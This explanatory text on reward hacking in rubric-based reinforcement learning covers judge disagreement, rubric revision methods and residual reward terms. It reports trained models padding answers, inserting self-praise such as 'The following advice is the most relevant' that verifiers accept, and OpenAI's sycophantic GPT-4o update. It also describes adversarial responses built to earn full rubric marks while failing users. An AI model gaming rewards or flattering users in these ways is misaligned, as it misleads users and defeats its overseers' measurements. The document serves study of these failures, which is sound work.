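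OpenAI's written standards included avoiding sycophancy, but its release tests didn't check for it. The company also thinks a change in the balance of reward signals caused some of the problem, so this was not purely an omission.

### Are rubric-free judges any better?

A rubric-free judge is also a proxy. When it disagrees with a rubric, at least one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

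The "rubric-free" judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also worked from a list, the five dimensions in the earlier table. Two of these, conciseness and relevance, penalize padding. The judges also had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. The trained model's responses were long and contained more false claims, so a judge without these instructions might have rated them higher.

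The argument about constant bias doesn't resolve this objection. A judge that is consistently biased against long answers will favor a model less as its answers get longer, even if nothing else about them gets worse.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a different small model on rubrics in four fields and asked two judges, neither of which received a rubric, to compare it with the untrained version. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

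| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse after training and the writing better. They disagreed almost completely on science, so a developer using only one judge would have reached a confident conclusion that the other judge's ratings contradicted.

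In CHERRL, a holistic judge missed a known problem. A model trained with a planted bonus learned to praise itself. It scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole responses, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the same features that the bonus rewarded.

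The medical result is more secure because several kinds of evidence agree: the panel, the two rubric-free judges, and the sharp fall in score on held-out physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The same model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not restore the lost points, so a dislike of long answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Language models that act as judges also often favor longer answers, which would have helped the trained model.

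Still, language models did all the grading, even on the physicians' criteria, and they may share errors. Human experts had checked the reference panel's verdicts on individual criteria, and its members agreed with the experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but the check did not cover the panel members' overall preferences.

A developer could resolve much of this doubt with a modest number of human judgments. In the medical example, the residual of one reader's judgment has a variance of 0.24. If 100 readers each judged a different answer, the average residual would have a standard error of √(0.24 / 100), or about 0.05. The final drift of −0.40 would be eight standard errors below zero, and the earlier drift of −0.14 would be nearly three. The readers should see answers from before and after training in random order, without knowing which is which. They also need enough time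 and medical knowledge to notice flaws in an answer that pleases them at first.

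## What should be done once a missing consideration is found?

Once readers confirm that a schema leaves out something they care about, such as relevance, adding it to the list is often the right repair. But a new attribute changes what the other scores mean, and a model can learn to game it like any other. A developer can also revise the list continually during training, stop training earlier, or add a reward term for whatever people value that nobody has named.

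### Revising a list by hand

Raters need somewhere to record what doesn't fit the list, usually an "other" option with a text box. This works like continuous explanation mining. The developer reads the entries on a schedule, such as after every 1,000 judgments, and looks for groups of similar ones. A nearly empty box is weak evidence that the list is complete, because ticking a listed attribute is quicker than writing a sentence.

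It helps to settle the rules for changing the list in advance, including what happens to old data.

| Change | Reason to make it | What to do with old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Add an attribute | It improves predictions of held-out choices, and people want it to count | Rate the old answers on it |
| Split an attribute | It covers two qualities that people weigh differently | Re-rate the old answers on both |
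| Merge two attributes | Raters cannot tell them apart | Combine the existing scores |
| Drop an attribute | Predictions are as good without it, and nobody wants it to count | Recompute the totals |

HelpSteer's "correctness" attribute could be split, since it combines accuracy with completeness. Dropping attributes that have little effect on predictions could wrongly remove safety, because a quality that matters in one answer out of 1,000 will barely change them.

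A new attribute is of little use if raters apply it differently. Suppose two raters each decide whether 200 answers keep to the question, and they agree on 170, or 85%. If each says yes to 80% of the answers, they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this, which gives (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. The raters reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so the definition probably needs work.

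Developers should record each score with the version number of the criteria list used to compute it. The earlier rubric had one essential, one important and one optional criterion, and a response that met the essential and optional ones scored 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. If the developer adds another important criterion and the same response fails it, the score drops to 1.3 / 2.7 = 0.48. A chart that mixed the two versions would show this drop as a decline in quality, even though only the rubric had changed.

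*A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) offers a procedure for deciding when a taxonomy is finished. The developer first states the taxonomy's purpose and the conditions for stopping. In each round, the developer either groups new examples by what they have in common or proposes categories from theory and looks for examples of them. The developer stops when a round meets all the conditions. The objective conditions include that the developer has examined a representative sample, that every category has at least one example, and that the last round added, merged or split nothing. Other conditions require judgment, such as whether the taxonomy is concise, comprehensive and easy to extend.

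The last round of searching may find nothing new just by chance. If a consideration appears in 0.5% of answers, a round of 200 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Having two people search independently helps, because the overlap between what they find gives a rough estimate of how much both missed (a method called capture-recapture).

### A worked case from translation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a typology of translation errors that grew out of a European research project in the early 2010s. Its first versions defined more than 100 error types, and each user chose the ones that suited the job. Its maintainers later aligned it with a rival industry framework and reorganized it around seven top-level categories: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions, audience appropriateness, and design and markup. They also renamed some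 categories, such as "fluency", which became "linguistic conventions".

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a version of MQM to evaluate machine translation. Professional translators marked each error and gave it a severity and a category, which could be "other". A major error usually carried a penalty of 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so a sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor lapses of style would lose 7 points.

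Storing the marked errors, and not just the totals, makes revision much easier. If the developer changes a weight or merges two categories, a computer can recalculate every old score. If the developer splits a category, only the errors already in it need to be reviewed. Adding a category takes the most work, because translators may never have marked errors of the new kind, and "other" will contain only some of them. An attribute schema with one rating per scale has no marked passages to review, so splitting an attribute means rating the answers again.

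For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA collected overall preferences and the reasons for them instead of extending HelpSteer's list of five attributes. The second HelpSteer release had kept the same list as the first, yet coherence and verbosity correlated less strongly with helpfulness. The responses and the annotation process had changed between the two releases, so their scores were not comparable even though the attributes were the same.

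### Letting a language model revise the rubric

Manual revision is too slow for rubrics that differ for every prompt, and training can create unforeseen problems. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds irrelevant detail about how the resulting solid behaves in acid still gets full marks.

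Their method adds criteria during training. Before each update, a second language model compares responses from the model in training with responses from a control, either the original model or the model from one step earlier. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Comparing eight pairs of responses per prompt yields about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed. One criterion penalized "over-specification and over-enumeration", which would catch the padding in the limewater answer.

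The method doesn't test the new criteria in any other way, such as by checking whether they predict anyone's choices or whether their weights are right. Training with the extra criteria still gave a win rate of 55.0% on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each response with another model's. Training with fixed human-written rubrics gave 46.4%, and adding the same general requirements to every prompt gave only 44.4%. Response length probably explains much of the gain, though, because the score rose only from 28.0% to 30.4% when the test corrected for length.

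Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, choose more carefully which responses to compare. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. To balance reward against this penalty optimally, the trained model must multiply each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the original model's responses have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the tenth with the highest rewards will make up 63% of what the trained model writes, and the bottom half less than 1%. Errors in ranking the best responses therefore do far more damage than errors in ranking the worst.

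The method looks for omissions among the best responses before training starts. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt, and the method uses it to score a pool of responses from strong models. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring responses and adds or revises criteria to distinguish them. In one medical case, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to recommend urgent imaging. This resembles the matched-pair test, except that a language model identifies the difference and decides whether it matters.

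The table shows the results for a small model trained on health questions. The win rate is against a stronger version of the same model.

| Pairs used to refine each rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One, from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One, from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four, from a stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four, from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

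GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so the win rates may partly reflect its own biases. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote the criteria. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it.

### Attacking the rubric first

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also works before training, but it tests whether a bad response could get full marks, which neither method above does. One language model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion and still fail the user. For instance, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia.

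The attack counts only if the verifier gives the bad response full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. Another model then repairs the rubric. The repair is accepted only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria remain. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the finished rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics written directly from the prompt did so 70.1% of the time, those from *Chasing the Tail* 74.0%, and their own 77.1%. In training, their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

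The attacker has to produce an actual response. When it only described possible defects and the repair model worked from those descriptions, the average fell to 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat comparisons, the resulting rubrics did worse than the unrepaired ones (69.1% against 74.7%), probably because they penalized good responses for faults they didn't have. Asking a language model to list what a rubric is missing can therefore make the rubric worse.

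The rubrics hardly grew. In one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66, so most repairs made existing criteria more precise. The main weakness is that language models do all the checking. If the judge model doesn't rate a defect as serious, the attack fails and the omission stays. A developer could add a test on answers that people have already rated highly, to see whether a repair lowers those answers' scores.

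### When the criterion exists but the wording is loose

Sometimes the model neglects a quality that is already on the list. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a criterion that requires a response to ask where the patient lives. The verifier marked this criterion as met when the response only noted that guidelines vary by region.

Their method rewrites such criteria between stages of training, using the model's latest responses. It accepts a new wording only if the change makes grading on held-out responses agree more closely with a reference panel, and a separate review confirms that the requirement is the same. It also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average, with limits so that a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one.

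The method raised three small models' accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points over ordinary training on a fixed rubric. Its advantage over the best alternative training algorithm was only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each result comes from a single run. The method also changes how the verifier assigns credit, so the revised wording accounts for only part of the improvement.

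This method cannot add a relevance criterion to a rubric that lacks one, because every revision must preserve the original requirements. It suits a developer whose diagnosis points to poor measurement or poor weights. A developer whose matched-pair tests show a real omission needs a method that can add criteria.

### What a new criterion can break

In the medical example, the fitted weight of 0.1 on completeness already accounts for lost relevance. If the developer adds relevance at its true weight of 0.4 without changing the weight on completeness, the new score counts that loss twice. An answer that becomes one standard deviation more complete and half a standard deviation less relevant is 0.1 better, but its score changes by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Refitting all the weights avoids this.

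Overlapping criteria cause the same problem. If a rubric gains both "keeps to the question" and "contains no unrelated material", a response with one stray paragraph loses marks under both. Removing duplicates helps only when the language model detects that two differently worded criteria measure the same thing.

Adding a criterion that nobody cares about can cancel the benefit of adding a missing one. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in a training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria, because each yes-or-no criterion can shift the reward by no more than its weight. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight. By the same reasoning, a spurious criterion adds its weight to this limit. If a rubric lacks one criterion of weight 3, adding it along with a spurious one of weight 2 lowers the total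 weight in the limit from 3 to 2. If the spurious one has a weight of 4, the total rises from 3 to 4.

A model can learn to exploit a new criterion without meeting it. Rezaei and colleagues mention earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the verifier often accepted these claims. A developer who added relevance to a medical rubric could reward that sentence.

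Fan and Yoon measured how often verifiers give such undeserved credit. They took 1,000 responses that had earned a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the criterion 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. If a verifier grades a new criterion this badly, training on it mostly teaches the model to sound as if it had met the requirement. Running the deletion test on the criterion before training would take little effort and would reveal the problem.

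### Changing the target as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical reason to keep revising a proxy even if it can never be complete. In their model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimizer off.

If the optimizer may waste resources, the best guaranteed outcome is a gain of zero, which the person gets by switching it off immediately. If the optimizer is efficient, the person can do better by rebuilding the proxy at each step from the attributes with the highest sensitivity (value gained per unit of resources). Every step is then an improvement, provided the optimizer moves slowly compared with the time between revisions. For a proxy with two attributes, the guarantee lasts until the three highest sensitivities are equal.

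In the recommendation website example, once spare resources have run out, ad revenue (A) and engagement (B) are at 3.7 each, and diversity (C) and well-being (D) are at 6 each. If the optimizer then raises A and B at the expense of C alone, the guarantee no longer applies once all three reach 4.62. That state is worth 19.86, compared with a best possible value of 20.

A different rule closes the gap. At each step, the proxy contains only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the optimizer must leave the others unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best state if people's utility has no increasing returns and the resource constraint has a suitable shape. In this example, closing the gap takes three trades.

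| Step | A | B | C | D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee ends | 4.62 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 6 | 19.86 |
| Trade D for A | 5.35 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.35 | 19.95 |
| Trade A for B | 5 | 5 | 4.62 | 5.35 | 19.97 |
| Trade D for C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy in this sequence uses at most two attributes, yet together they reach the optimum. *MetaRubric* offers slight evidence that the sequence also matters in practice. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the final rubric alone, it achieved only 5% of the full method's gain on HealthBench-Hard. They suspect that a rubric adapted to a model's mistakes late in training is poorly suited to its mistakes early in training.

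But someone must know which attributes are most sensitive, including those outside the current proxy. Neth explains that people use proxies, optimizing only a few features, because the rest are difficult or impossible to measure. If the website's designers left out well-being because they could not measure it, they can hardly tell when it has become the scarcest of the four attributes.

This objection is less damaging for known attributes that are hard to measure. A reward needs a score for each of perhaps millions of posts, while choosing the next proxy needs only an occasional ranking. A yearly survey could show that well-being has become scarce even if it can't score individual posts. The objection still holds for an attribute that nobody has thought of, because such an attribute can never be chosen for the proxy.

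### Stopping when things get worse

A less demanding rule is to stop when people's overall judgments of the model start to get worse, then return to the best earlier version. This only requires comparing overall value at different times, without listing what is missing or knowing any sensitivities. Going back is easier with software than the general theory suggests because a developer can restore an old model exactly, though some effects, such as a website losing its community, may not be reversible.

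Small declines are hard to detect, however. In the medical training example, the true gain in value was 0.10 early on and had fallen to 0.01 by the next check. One reader's judgment has a variance of 0.50. If the developer compares n separately judged answers from each version, the difference has a standard error of √(0.50/n + 0.50/n), or 1/√n. Detecting a drop of 0.09 at two standard errors takes about 500 judgments per version. Detecting residual drift takes fewer judgments because the schema's predictions remove some of the variation, but a falling residual only means that the score overstates the gain, and the model may still be improving.

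Stopping also gives up whatever further training could have achieved with a better reward. It makes most sense as a safeguard while the developer looks for the missing attribute.

### A reward term for what has no name

A developer can let people's overall choices contribute to the reward directly, without first naming the missing consideration. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network with two outputs, or heads. The overall head learns from pairwise choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. The attribute head learns to predict ratings such as correctness and verbosity. Both use the same internal representation of the text, and training minimizes the sum of their errors.

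The overall head can use relevance if the representation contains it, even though no rating covers it. Training the two heads together also improved both. With 40,000 pairwise choices and the HelpSteer2 ratings, a small model's overall head averaged 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for a model trained only on choices. A larger model's attribute head reached 79.9, compared with 66.0 when trained alone.

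The researchers also used the overall head to train a chatbot and graded the results with a separate, larger reward model. That grade kept rising, but when they trained with some other reward models, it fell as those models' own scores rose. The larger model was also trained on preference data, so it could miss the same considerations as the models it was used to check.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average score on the listed attributes. A guarantee that high attribute scores imply a high overall score would be more useful for dealing with omissions. The theorem doesn't provide one, and it couldn't in general, because an answer can be correct and complete without being relevant. A developer who trains only on the attribute head's scores therefore still has the original problem of missing considerations, however accurate that head becomes.

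Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the named part and the unnamed part separate. Their reward for a robot is

total reward = prior reward + learned residual

The prior is a fixed rule that exists before training, such as "keep the hand close to the object". The residual is a small network that takes the prior's value as one of its inputs and learns from preferences between short clips of behavior. Training fits the sum of the two to the preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the residual has to learn only what the prior gets wrong.

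In simulated tasks such as unlocking a door, a robot trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while one trained on the sum of the prior and the residual reached 100%. Some of these priors were incomplete. One, for example, covered staying close to the object but not where the object should go. The residual could even overcome a prior with its sign reversed. In most experiments, a program with access to the true reward supplied the preferences, but the method also did better in a smaller test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons.

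The same structure would suit an attribute schema, though Cao and colleagues worked only on robots. In the medical example, the prior would be 0.5C + 0.1K, and the residual would have to learn 0.2K + 0.4R from readers' choices. The developer could still read the prior. If the residual began to decide many comparisons, the developer would have reason to study those answers and look for an attribute to name. Cao and colleagues limit the residual to between −1 and 1 at each step. A similar limit would restrict how much a chatbot could gain by exploiting errors in the residual, but too tight a limit would prevent the residual from fully correcting a serious omission.

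### Can the same judgments train a model and check it?

Both designs put the evidence that revealed the omission into the reward, so it no longer works as an independent check. While the reward contains only named attributes, a fall in holistic judgments of the answers shows that something is wrong with the list of attributes. Once the reward includes a model of those judgments, training raises that model's score whether or not the answers improve, so a developer who evaluates the chatbot with the same model will see good results either way.

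The first defense is to hold some judgments back. Most of the pairwise choices can go into the reward, while a few hundred fresh ones, on new prompts and new answers, serve only as a check. Because the check needs so few judgments, it is a weak reason to keep all holistic judgments out of training. If they were all kept out, training could make the model's answers less relevant, and the judgments could be used only to detect the loss, not to prevent it.

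Held-back judgments also become less reliable as a test the more they are used. Suppose a developer has 100 readers judge each of 20 equally good versions of a model, then picks the version with the highest average. Each average has a standard error of about 0.07, so the highest of the 20 will on average be 0.13 too high, which is more than the whole early gain in the medical example. The winner needs another round of judgments that played no part in choosing it, and so does a rubric revised in response to earlier checks.

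New judgments from the same kind of reader can expose errors in the reward model, but not errors that the readers share. The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update before release judged new responses, but they probably enjoyed flattery as much as the users whose ratings had shaped the reward. An independent check therefore needs people who judge under different conditions, for example after seeing how the advice turned out.
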